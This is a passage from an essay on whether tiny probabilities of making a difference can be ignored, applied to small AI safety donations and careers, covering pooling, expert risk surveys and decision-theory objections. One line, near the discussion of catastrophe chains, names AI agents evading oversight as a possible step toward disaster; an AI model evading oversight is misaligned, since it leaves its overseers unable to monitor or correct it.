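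Shivani needs much stronger evidence. Her gift has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, so to reach one in a million it would have to be evidence of 9,999 other gifts of the same size. Most AI safety money comes from a few large funders, and her decision is little evidence of what they will do. Some people would also count the decisions of similar agents elsewhere in a very large universe. That makes the number easy to reach, but the case for donating then depends on cosmology. Kosonen also cites an argument by MacAskill and colleagues that altruists who are unsure which decision theory is right should generally follow the evidential one, even if they think the causal one more likely. Their reason is that having many similar decision-makers raises the stakes under the evidential theory but not under the causal one.

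### Who belongs to the group

Pooling also requires deciding whom to include. Kosonen asks whether small children, animals, intelligent aliens or AI systems would count. The evidential approach counts agents in proportion to their similarity to oneself. The philosopher Christopher Kutz's account of joint action suggests including only people who intend to contribute to the same end. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* tentatively suggested including everyone who takes the same action, perhaps on a different scale, though its author agreed that this was underspecified. A reader of the essay asked whether the group should include the people who create the problem. For AI, that could put companies racing to build dangerous systems in the same pool as safety donors, and the pool as a whole might raise the risk.

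Drawing the group narrowly brings the dilemmas back. In another of Kosonen's cases, an asteroid is heading for each of many planets, and each planet has one defence system with a tiny chance of working. If the people on each planet ignore the other planets, nobody fires and every planet is lost. If they all fired, at least one planet would probably survive. The same can happen between generations if each considers only the choices of people alive at the time.

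Counting the whole group's probability makes a person's right choice depend on strangers. Under this approach, a person who has the only missile should keep her money, but she should launch if a billion other people have missiles too, even though her own is no more likely to hit. This conflicts with separability, the principle that events a choice cannot affect should not change which option is better. The conflict may not be decisive, because Kosonen points to Russell's proof that separability is inconsistent with another very plausible principle about comparing risks, provided that large enough gains in one place can always make up for losses in another. People who don't discount tiny probabilities may therefore have to give up separability too.

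Pooling the choices of a wide group also leaves very little to discount. A reader of *Some thoughts on fanaticism* imagined that everyone on Earth had to choose between a trivial inconvenience and a one-in-a-million risk of an agonising experience. If everybody ignores risks that small, about 8,000 people will suffer the agony, which everyone agrees is worse than eight billion trivial inconveniences. The author replied that the 8,000 were just unlucky, but was more inclined to pool the choices if each person's inconvenience would protect somebody else. The reader found it strange to treat a risk to others differently from the same risk to oneself. By similar steps, the pool could grow to include every choice that might help or harm anyone.

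Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, uses a similar idea to argue for expected value. Zhao argues that when people consider each decision as part of a larger series, all but the most risk-averse would prefer always to choose the option with the highest expected value. Pooling involves thinking about decisions in much the same way, so people who accept it may have no use for a threshold.

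Even if people agreed on whom to include in the group, they would not know how many tiny-probability choices its members face. Kosonen describes how the reasoning becomes circular when a person thinks there is a tiny chance that countless others face such choices. If she ignores that chance, the group is small and she is right to ignore it, but if she takes it into account, the group is huge and she is right to do so. This is less of a problem for AI safety, where people have at least counted the money and the staff.

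Act-utilitarians have a more basic objection, because they compare the options open to them by the welfare each might produce. "Everyone launches" is not an option for any one person, and she cannot work out the group's chance of success from the options she does have. One critic of Kosonen's argument concludes that pooling must rest on reasons other than welfare. Anyone who wants to be both an act-utilitarian and a discounter will find this hard to answer. An act-utilitarian who maximises expected value doesn't face the problem, because a launch that saves three lives in expectation is already worth a moderate sacrifice.

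### Chances that stand or fall together

Even if a tiny probability can count when enough people face it, Pascal's mugger can't make it more likely that someone collects his reward by approaching more people. Kosonen points out that their chances are not independent, since the mugger either has magic powers or does not. Suppose he makes his offer to 10¹⁶ people, each of whom puts the probability that he has magic powers at 10⁻¹⁶. However many of them pay him, the probability that anyone collects is still 10⁻¹⁶. If their chances were independent, it would be 63%.

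A simple model covers the missiles and the mugger. Let q be the probability of some fact on which everybody's contribution depends, and let r be the chance that one contribution succeeds if that fact holds. One person's chance is then q × r. If the contributions are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one of N people succeeds is

q × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ],

which can never be greater than q. For the missiles, q is close to 1 and r is one in a billion, so more people means a better chance. For the mugger, q is 10⁻¹⁶ and r is 1, so more people make no difference.

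As Clatterbuck reports for Rethink Priorities, Chappell explains the contrast by where the probabilities come from. The missile has a known small chance of working, while the mugger's victim doubts whether paying could bring about the reward at all. Kaczmarek makes a similar distinction in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*. A mugger promises to save a quadrillion people by magic, and a warlord promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Both rewards are very unlikely, but the magic would require a model of the world that hardly anybody believes, whereas snow in Los Angeles is merely rare. Kaczmarek would allow people to ignore the first offer but not the second. This test can give a different result from pooling. If a million people take the warlord's offer, they all depend on the same snowfall, so their numbers don't raise the chance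 of success, but the offer still passes Kaczmarek's test because snow is believable.

Shivani's chance of preventing an AI catastrophe depends on both shared and separate factors. All donors to the next $1 billion need the world to be heading for a catastrophe and that billion to be enough to prevent it, so the group's chance can't exceed 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵. Her own δ is far smaller only because she supplies one gift out of 100,000. If exactly one of those gifts is the tipping point, the donors' separate chances add up to 10⁻⁵. Pooling therefore helps her much as it helps the people with missiles, but only up to 10⁻⁵.

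The group can reduce the risk by less if everyone relies on the same research approach. Suppose all the money goes into one method, which has a probability a of working on AI systems far more capable than today's. The group can then lower the baseline risk p by at most p × a. With a baseline risk of 0.1%, this reduction is below Buffon's threshold if a is under 10%, below Condorcet's if a is under about 0.7%, and below the regulators' if a is under 0.1%. Someone who thinks the whole field relies on one method that is very unlikely to work could therefore discount the whole group's contribution.

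Variety raises the limit again. If ten independent methods each have a 1% chance of working, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one works. AI safety work is varied. Almost half of the roughly 1,100 people counted in 2025 worked on governance, advocacy and similar things, which could succeed even if every technical method failed. But the technical methods may share assumptions, such as that lessons from today's models will carry over to much more capable ones. If that assumption is false, projects that look very different could all fail together. A donor who considers this likely should not treat the projects' chances as independent.

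Pooling by field has the opposite problem, because hopeless projects can benefit from being grouped with promising ones. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* imagines a researcher called Goofus whose work lowers existential risk by 1 in 10²⁰, which the author is comfortable rounding down to zero. But if Goofus is grouped with other AI safety researchers, his work counts too, and with the essay's figure of 10²⁴ future people, it is worth 10,000 lives. The author could put Goofus in a separate group of people doing similarly unpromising work. But a discounter who can divide groups that finely could also put Shivani's gift in its own group.

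### One person's choices over a lifetime

Monton and Nicholas J. J. Smith defend pooling probabilities across the choices in one person's life. According to Kosonen, they hold that a person must judge relevantly similar choices together, and should not discount if their total probability is above the threshold. So a driver can have reason to wear a seat belt for every mile. They assume that a rational person can commit now to her later choices, and so can choose the whole series as a plan.

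Shivani can commit to giving every year, but she can't commit 10,000 strangers to giving as well. Someone can therefore accept pooling probabilities over one person's lifetime and reject pooling them across a group. At the regulators' threshold, that person would still ignore Shivani's giving, because even forty years of $10,000 gifts have too low a combined probability of making a difference.

Even for one person, it is hard to decide which risks to count together. A reader of *Some thoughts on fanaticism* asked about someone who will travel 250 miles by car and 250 by bicycle, where the risk of dying on each trip is below the threshold but the combined risk is above it. The author would count the two together, along with any other decisions that might kill the traveller. The reader worried that, because people make so many decisions, this would make the effective threshold far lower than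 the one a person had chosen.

The essay also describes how a person can keep track of lost probability when she repeatedly accepts slightly worse odds for a bigger prize. She ignores each small loss at first but adds it to a running total, and she counts the whole total once it reaches the threshold. If the threshold is one in a million and each trade lowers her chance of winning by one in ten million, she ignores the first nine losses and counts all ten when she considers the tenth trade. This is reasonable for one person, who bears every loss herself. The same method would give the first 9,999 donors in a line of donors like Shivani no credit, and would give the 10,000th credit for everyone's gifts.

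### Kosonen's two-way argument

Kosonen leaves most of these problems open, arguing that however they are resolved, discounting gives no good reason to dismiss AI safety work. If collective difference-making is plausible, Shivani should not ignore her gift, because she and the other donors together have a non-negligible chance of preventing a catastrophe. If it is implausible, discounters have no way out of Each-We dilemmas, so discounting is implausible too.

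The first half of the argument works only if the group's chance is above the threshold. Kosonen's own figure of 1 in 100,000 is below Buffon's threshold. Pooling also doesn't bring some other efforts against existential risk above the threshold, including real asteroid detection. Even removing the whole risk that a large asteroid ends humanity in the next century would lower the probability of extinction by only about 7 × 10⁻¹¹, which is below every proposed threshold except Monton's. Kosonen accepts that people may be unable to do enough about some existential risks, even together.

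The second half depends on how much an Each-We dilemma counts against a theory. Parfit pointed out that common-sense morality faces such dilemmas too, because it tells parents to put their own children first, which can leave everybody's children worse off. Few people give up common-sense morality for that reason. But parents have a special tie to their children, whereas a discounter who doesn't launch her missile can appeal only to a tiny probability.

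Nicholas J. J. Smith's permissive version of discounting can make the dilemma less severe. It allows people to ignore the chance of a hit without requiring them to, so nobody who launches makes a mistake. But it still permits a billion people to let the asteroid hit to spare themselves a moderate sacrifice, which is hardly easier to accept. Tail discounters can often avoid the dilemma without pooling, and they already count Shivani's gift.

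Kosonen's argument therefore succeeds against someone who dismisses Shivani's gift only because one donor's chance is below one in a million, and who agrees that the people with missiles should launch them. It fails against someone who accepts that those people may stand aside, or who thinks AI safety donors are all relying on the same hopeless idea. For a follower of Buffon, the question is whether the whole effort can lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, which is far easier if that probability is 10% than if it is 0.1%.

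## What a high probability of AI catastrophe does to the answer

Most groups that have estimated the baseline risk p give higher figures than Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1%. A higher p makes the problem more important, but it does less to keep one person's contribution from being ignored as too unlikely to matter, and under some rules it doesn't help at all. A figure like 10% is therefore not enough to remove every worry about tiny probabilities, although some people think it is.

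### Surveys, panels and named experts

The often-quoted 5% median comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. In autumn 2023, 1,321 researchers who had published in leading AI venues estimated the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) looked at the individual answers and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The question set no date, so one researcher could have been thinking of this century and another of the next thousand years. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, ran it again in 2024, but her methodology notes, AI Impacts' *FAQ*, still listed those results as forthcoming in October 2025, and Kauk was still using the 2023 answers in November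 2026.

A larger survey, of over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries, did not ask for a probability. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from it that existential risk is not what worries researchers most about AI. That is compatible with a 5% median, since a person can give catastrophe a 1-in-20 chance and still worry more about harms that are already happening.

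The most recent forecasts come from a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, they estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' answers for two scenarios. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by then, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. Three months after the panel closed, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, so the first scenario already looks dated. Neither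 set of figures is quite an estimate of p, because humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its people, and it could also lose control of its future without many deaths.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a much shorter period. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks anonymously over three rounds, reading one another's reasoning and revising their answers between rounds. A chart in Scribner (2026), *Here's how AI could kill us all*, gives their estimates of the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. The highest is 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities, and the lowest is 12.8%, for false information. Many risk-governance frameworks class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Catastrophic harm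 need not be existential, though, so these figures shouldn't be used in the formula for δ as estimates of existential risk.

Older forecasts differ more sharply. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute have summarised a 2022 tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent several months trying to persuade one another. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, and the two sides' estimates remained more than a hundredfold apart. In February 2026, 59 people at an invitation-only meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety estimated the risk of disaster from any cause.

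| Who answered | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptical side of the 22-person project | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned side of the same project | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% |
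| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI, no date | 5% |
| Leaders in the field, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |

Individual estimates have drawn more attention. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, calls such predictions irresponsible and expects that for the foreseeable future humans, not AI agents, will produce the new ideas needed for major improvements in AI. Scribner lists the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%, Elon Musk at around 20% and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, another prominent computer scientist, said only that doom is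 much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon but gives no probability.

These people are not all estimating the same event. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 10% to 25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" (quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025), which includes many outcomes short of extinction. Time limits also change when estimates are repeated. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) at one point changes Hubinger's time limit from a decade to "by 2030", which more than doubles the implied yearly risk.

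### Free ice cream and God's coin

Ozy Brennan argues in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* that probabilities like these are too high for a Pascal's wager. Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next ten years, and they answered 10%, 20%, 50% and sometimes 99%. Nobody multiplied a one-in-a-sextillion chance by septillions of future lives. People reason about 10% chances all the time. If a library gives out free ice cream one day a week, someone who has forgotten which day can sensibly walk over and check, although the chance of getting any is only about 14%.

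Brennan's own guess is much lower, perhaps 1%, but that is also an ordinary probability, roughly the chance that a given person has red hair. It is alarming for a new technology, since engineers who work on malaria vaccines or sodium-ion batteries don't think their work might kill everyone.

Brennan rejects reasoning from tiny probabilities because, once the odds reach one in a billion, people are more likely to confuse themselves than to learn anything, and the option that looks best will often look best because of mistakes in its favour. This makes Brennan's essay hard for a small donor to rely on. The chance that Shivani's $10,000 makes a difference (δ) is between one in 10 billion and eight in a billion, which is in the range where Brennan thinks people's reasoning becomes unreliable.

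A philosopher made this point in April 2026 with a story in which God will toss a coin at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger tells a passer-by that he will make the coin land heads if she gives him her wallet. She thinks there is a one-in-a-bajillion chance that he is telling the truth, but he reminds her that the toss will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. When she says that this sounds like Pascal's mugging, he replies that it can't be, because the probability of hell is 50%.

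The philosopher takes it as obvious that this reply shouldn't persuade her. The risk of hell is high, but her chance of preventing it is minute, and whether something is a mugging depends on the chance of making a difference. If the stranger is honest, the coin might have landed heads anyway, so paying lowers the probability of hell by one in two bajillion. With ten bajillion people at stake, that saves five people in expectation, so a passer-by who maximises expected value should pay.

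The story shows that a high p is not enough. It is weaker evidence that a tiny chance of making a difference is disqualifying, because the passer-by also has good reason to think the stranger is lying. Shivani's position is closer to that of the people with missiles, since nobody doubts that AI safety organisations exist and do research.

The discounting rules also give different answers in this story. Heaven and hell each have a probability of about 50%, so tail discounting, which ignores only the most extreme outcomes, still counts the stranger's tiny shift in those probabilities, and the passer-by should pay. State discounting ignores the state in which he is honest, so she may keep the wallet. Anyone who is sure she should keep it has a reason to reject tail discounting, the rule most favorable to small AI safety donations.

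The philosopher doesn't conclude that AI safety work is pointless. He or she thinks most readers have a high enough chance of averting a catastrophe, since they are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. But this doesn't give a probability, and plenty of people who want faster AI development are equally well connected. The earlier career estimates, which run from 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, are a better guide. All are far above one in a bajillion, but some are below one in a million.

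### Replies to the coin story

One reader replied that people who cite a high probability of catastrophe are usually talking about what society should do. They are answering the objection that it is absurd for a government to take drastic action over a far-fetched danger. A government that acts has a good chance of changing the outcome, so a high risk is enough to answer that objection. The philosopher agreed, but had mostly seen the argument used to reassure individuals who feared they were being talked into a career by a tiny chance of preventing catastrophe. Used that way, the argument also assumes that a high probability of catastrophe gives one person a high chance of averting it, which is too doubtful to leave unstated.

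Brennan's essay is mainly about what society should do. It calls for heavy regulation and a ban on deploying advanced AI that nobody has verified to be aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals people intend. State discounting doesn't rule out such policies, because a law's 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe would be far above every proposed threshold. But for each campaigner or legislator deciding whether to spend a year on that law, the chance that their own work makes the difference may still be small enough to ignore, unless the rule lets them count everyone's efforts together.

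Another objection is that the stranger either fixes the coin or does nothing, whereas AI safety work might cause a catastrophe. Most people in the field seem to think that some respected projects are making things worse, though they disagree about which ones. The philosopher accepted that both chances belong in the calculation. A person who maximises expected value can subtract one from the other, but state discounting may count only one of them. Suppose a career has a two-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe and a 0.9-in-a-million chance of causing one. At a threshold of one in a million, the rule counts only the good chance, so the career looks almost twice as valuable as it is.

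Some people decide whether a chance is too small to act on by how much they would have to give up. One sceptic accepted an estimate of 50 microdooms for a career, or 1 in 20,000, and still thought it too small a chance to build a working life around, but had no objection to voting, because it takes so little time. Others replied that nobody would call a lottery with a 1-in-20,000 chance of winning Pascalian if its tickets paid more than they cost on average. The sceptic is in effect using a threshold that rises with what the act requires a person to give up. If it rose proportionally, it would at least treat one gift of $10,000 and a thousand gifts of $10 alike, because δ also grows in proportion to the size of a small gift. None of the thresholds that Buffon, Condorcet and Monton proposed works this way.

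### How much p matters under each rule

Under tail discounting, if nothing could be worse than the catastrophe, a small gift counts only if p is above the threshold t. A risk of 10% is a thousand times Buffon's threshold, but 0.1% is already ten times that threshold, and the 0.12% estimate from the sceptical side of the Forecasting Research Institute's project is also above it. Shivani's gift therefore already counts when p is 0.1%, and raising p to 10% doesn't change that. The gift becomes more valuable only as δ grows.

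In the 2022 tournament, one forecaster in twenty, not counting seven who answered exactly zero, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ or less. That is below even the regulators' threshold of one in a million, so on these forecasters' estimates, tail discounting ignores the risk of extinction entirely.

Extreme pessimists can also fail the test, if they give survival a probability small enough to ignore. At Yampolskiy's 99.99%, survival has a probability of 1 in 10,000, exactly Buffon's threshold. If he were slightly more pessimistic, survival would fall entirely within the top slice, which a tail discounter ignores. The tail discounter would then treat the world as doomed and a small gift as worthless.

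Under state discounting, p matters only because it is one of the factors in δ. With Greaves and MacAskill's other inputs unchanged, Shivani's gift has

δ = p × 10⁻⁷.

| Baseline risk p | δ for $10,000 | Gift needed for a δ of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10⁻¹⁰ | $100 million |
| 1% | 10⁻⁹ | $10 million |
| 10% | 10⁻⁸ | $1 million |
| 50% | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | $200,000 |
| 100% | 10⁻⁷ | $100,000 |

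Raising p from 0.1% to 10% multiplies Shivani's δ by 100, but δ is still a hundred times too small to meet the regulators' threshold. Even if catastrophe were certain without further effort, her δ would be ten times too small. On these inputs, a state discounter using that threshold would therefore ignore her gift whatever the value of p, and so would a baseline tail discounter, whose rule also depends on δ.

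A career can be close enough to the threshold that p determines whether it counts. If the other inputs to the student's 2026 calculator stay the same, δ is about p × 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, which reaches one in a million when p is about 42%. A state discounter who agrees with the median researcher would therefore ignore the career, while one who puts the risk at 50% would count it.

A higher p can help in two other ways. If donors may pool their contributions, the next $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 1,000 when p is 10%, which is well above Buffon's threshold. And if small disturbances can change the course of history, a higher p makes any given act more likely to avert a catastrophe by luck. For the donation to survive state discounting at Buffon's threshold, such disturbances need to matter in about 1 in 10 possible worlds when p is 0.1%, but in only 1 in 900 when p is 10%.

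### When catastrophe looks almost certain

The table assumes that $1 billion removes the same fraction of the risk however high the risk is. That is hard to believe when the risk is very high. People who put p at 99% generally think that advanced AI is extremely difficult to control, and if they are right, another billion dollars probably won't reduce the risk much.

This can be modelled simply with log-odds. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the odds are p / (1 − p), so a 10% risk means odds of 1 to 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose a given effort always lowers the log-odds by the same amount k, which means it always divides the odds by the same number. An effort that halves the odds lowers a 50% risk to 33%, a fall of 17 percentage points. The same effort lowers a 10% risk to 5.3%, a fall of less than 5 points, and a 99% risk to 98%, a fall of about 1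 point.

For a small effort, calculus gives the size of the shift. If L is the log-odds, then p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᴸ), and the rate at which p changes with L is p(1 − p). So

δ ≈ k × p(1 − p).

Setting k to 10⁻⁷ makes Shivani's δ match Greaves and MacAskill's figure at a risk of 0.1%.

| Baseline risk p | p(1 − p) | δ for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10% | 0.09 | 9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
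| 90% | 0.09 | 9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 99% | 0.01 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 10⁻¹¹ |

When the risk is low, this model agrees closely with the earlier one. Shivani's δ is highest when p is 50%, and even then it is only 1 in 40 million. Above 50%, a higher estimate of the risk makes her gift less useful. Someone who shares Yampolskiy's estimate should conclude that her $10,000 has a tenth of the effect that Greaves and MacAskill calculated from their deliberately cautious estimate of 0.1%.

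The reason for a donor's estimate of p also matters. One donor might put the risk at 50% because she thinks the outcome is finely balanced and depends on what people do. Another might give equal weight to two theories, one that puts the risk at 99% and one that puts it at 1%. Her overall estimate is also 50%, but p(1 − p) is about 0.01 under either theory, so her gift has about 1/25 the effect of the first donor's. People who exchange estimates of p(doom) rarely say which position they hold.

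No one has tested whether safety work shifts the log-odds by a constant amount. A pessimist might think that only an international treaty could prevent catastrophe, and that a treaty is within reach. That person can consistently hold that p is very high without a treaty and that work on one is unusually valuable. The model is best taken as a reason not to assume that δ always rises with p.

### Estimates that nobody can check

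Hinton said on CNN that anyone who gives a probability of AI catastrophe is making a wild guess. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". No one has any record of AI causing extinction, whereas rain forecasters have physics and long records, and people who estimate the danger of flying have a century of accident data. She argues that averaging many experts' hunches only produces another hunch. She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who deny that forecasters have any special knowledge or models that make their guesses about AI extinction better than other people's.

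A good deal of evidence supports her. When researchers changed the wording of a question about existential risk, the general public's median answer fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. Results also depend on who takes part. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found an average estimate of 50.5% among people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject, three times the researchers' mean on a similar question.

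AI systems' answers vary much less than people's. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. More expensive models gave somewhat higher figures. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect the models' training data, which include published polls of experts, so treating the models' answers as further evidence would mean counting the same opinions twice.

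However, poor evidence about p is not evidence that p is tiny. Under tail discounting, Shivani's gift still counts if the baseline risk is above 1 in 10,000, even at Buffon's threshold. To dismiss the gift, a person must be confident that the risk is lower than that, and someone who thinks nobody can estimate the risk has little basis for such confidence. Even a reader who is 99% sure that the sceptics' 0.12% is right, and gives a 1% chance to the concerned group's 20%, has an overall estimate of 0.99 × 0.12% + 0.01 × 20%, or about 0.32%, which is 32 times Buffon's threshold.

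A more promising way to argue for a very low p is to examine how a catastrophe would have to unfold. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) decline to estimate a probability but set out an illustrative chain of steps. A hazardous use or failure of AI has to cause serious real-world effects, these have to spread widely, attempts to intervene have to fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe has to follow, and humanity has to fail to recover, making the loss permanent. They stress that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the others.

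The chain has six transitions. If each had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a probability of 1.6%. At 20% each, it would be 0.0064%, which is below Buffon's threshold. Modest disagreements about each step can therefore move p from one side of t to the other. But people who multiply such chains tend to underestimate the probability of disaster, because recovery is also likely to fail if the institutions meant to intervene are weak, and because several different routes may lead to the same disaster.

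Sienicki and Sienicki's approach also addresses a complaint that higher probability estimates can't answer. Some sceptics who call AI safety Pascalian object to people making demands of others, especially through politics, on the basis of arguments with no track record. They would object whether the proposed risk was 1% or 50%. Evidence about particular steps, such as how often AI agents evade oversight and how quickly people notice, could change their minds.

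For a state discounter, the weakness of the evidence about p matters only near the threshold. The probability attached to Shivani's $10,000 stays below one in a million across the whole range of opinion about p, so she doesn't need to settle the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun. The person choosing a career does, because on the student's inputs the work counts if p is 45% but is worthless if p is 40%, and no survey or panel is precise enough to distinguish those two figures.

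## Checking whether the rule gives consistent advice

If a few percentage points of baseline risk can make a whole career worthless under a rule, that rule ought to give good advice in simpler cases. Philosophers test decision rules by looking for cases where a rule ranks a clearly worse option above a better one, or where someone who follows it step by step is certain to lose.

### Two long shots, one better than the other

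Suppose the threshold is one in a million and Shivani can give her money to either of two AI safety groups. The first would lower the risk of catastrophe by one in a billion. The second would succeed in every case where the first would, and also in other cases that are equally likely overall, so it would lower the risk by two in a billion. State discounting ignores both chances and treats the gifts as equally good. This violates the principle of dominance, under which one option is better than another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens and might turn out better.

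The usual fix is to let the ignored probabilities break ties. Barrett (*In Defence of Moderation*, 2024) ranks options by their discounted value and uses ordinary expected value only when the discounted values are equal. Shivani then picks the second group. Not every discounter can use this fix. Kowalczyk notes in *Saving Fanaticism* that Monton suggests adding dominance principles to his rule, whereas Nicholas J. J. Smith's version has to reject them in some cases with infinitely many outcomes.

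The repair also works only for exact ties. If the better group charges a one-cent processing fee, the tie disappears, and under the rule Shivani should choose the other group to save the cent, even though this halves her chance of preventing a catastrophe. That choice doesn't violate dominance, because she is almost certain to end up a cent richer, but few people who cared about the outcome would make it.

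### Choosing the worse lottery

Rules based on the difference one makes can also favor a stochastically dominated option, a more serious failure that tie-breaking can't fix. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. On most decision theories, people should prefer the dominant option. Barrett gives a case where these rules favor the dominated one, with five equally likely states and outcomes measured in lives.

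| | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If one does nothing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| After saving one person for certain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| After a gamble with a 20% chance of saving 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Someone who ignores probabilities of 20% or less counts one life gained from the sure rescue and none from the gamble, so she chooses the sure rescue. But the sure rescue leaves 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 people alive with equal probability, and the gamble leaves 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1,000, so anyone who cared only about how many people live would gamble. State discounting and baseline tail discounting both wrongly favor the sure rescue. Tail discounting trims both lotteries to 2, 3 and 4, and the tie is then broken by expected value, which favors the gamble.

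Nobody would ignore a 20% chance, but the same construction works for one in a million. Suppose there are a million equally likely states and, if one does nothing, a different number of people live in each, from 0 to 999,999. Saving one person for certain raises every total by one, so the totals run from 1 to 1,000,000. A gamble that adds 12 trillion lives in the state that started with none produces the same set of totals, except that 12 trillion replaces the million. A discounter who compares differences ignores the one-in-a-million chance and still chooses the sure rescue.

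These cases are contrived, since the gamble succeeds exactly when things would otherwise go worst. Great uncertainty about the rest of the world can have a similar effect without that coincidence. Nobody knows how many people and animals have ever lived, or how good their lives were. Let S be the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the total value that a choice can't affect. If extreme totals are likely enough, a probability q of a vast benefit stochastically dominates saving v lives for certain whenever q is greater than about v/S. If S is 10 billion lives, the cut-off for two lives is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Shivani's lowest δ, 10⁻¹⁰, is just below it, but her other estimates are at least ten times higher. Someone who ignores her gift on those estimates may have to reject stochastic dominance.

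### Paying twice and ending up where one started

Independence is one of the four conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof. As Kosonen states it, someone who prefers X to Y should also prefer a chance of X to an equal chance of Y, if she would otherwise get the same thing in both cases. Discounting rules violate Independence because mixing an option with something else can push an outcome's probability below the threshold.

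People who violate Independence are vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. Barrett illustrates one with two boxes and an unrealistically high threshold of 5%.

| | 5% | 5% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the boxes winners? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Risky | $1,000,000 | $0 | $20 |
| Safe | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10 |

A tail discounter trims 5% of the probability from each end of each box's range of outcomes. That removes both the million dollars and the zero from Risky, which is then worth $20, while Safe is worth $65. If she can have Risky for nothing or Safe for $5, she pays the $5. The seller then tells her whether the boxes are winners. If they are not, Risky contains $20 and Safe $10. If they are, Risky offers an even chance of a million dollars, and that chance is far above the threshold. In either case she will pay another $5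 to switch to Risky, so she ends up paying $10 for a box she could have had for nothing.

A more careful person would foresee this and take Risky at once, but she too would lose money in a slightly different case. Suppose she can pay $5 for Safe now, or wait for the news and then take either box for free. She knows that after the news she would choose Risky, which she currently values at only $20, so she pays for Safe now, even though she could have taken Safe for free after the news.

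The standard reply is resolute choice, which means making the best plan at the start and sticking to it. She would plan to wait and then take Safe whatever she learns. This saves her $5, but if the boxes turn out to be winners, she has to take $1,000 over an even chance of a million, which is now a serious mistake by her own rule. It is hard to see why she should stick to an earlier plan when she has learned something new and reasoned correctly from it. Kosonen considers this money pump a difficult challenge for anyone who wants to discount small probabilities.

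A career in AI safety can raise a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a graduate's δ is 5 × 10⁻⁷, all of it from a one-in-four chance that a new research method proves sound. If the method proves sound, her δ rises to 2 × 10⁻⁶. At a threshold of one in a million, state discounting implies that the career is worthless today and that she should give up her place for any small benefit. If she learns next year that the method is sound, the rule will imply that she should give up a great deal to get the place back. She isn't certain to lose by following the rule, but its advice depends on when she applies it.

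### Small steps to a tiny probability

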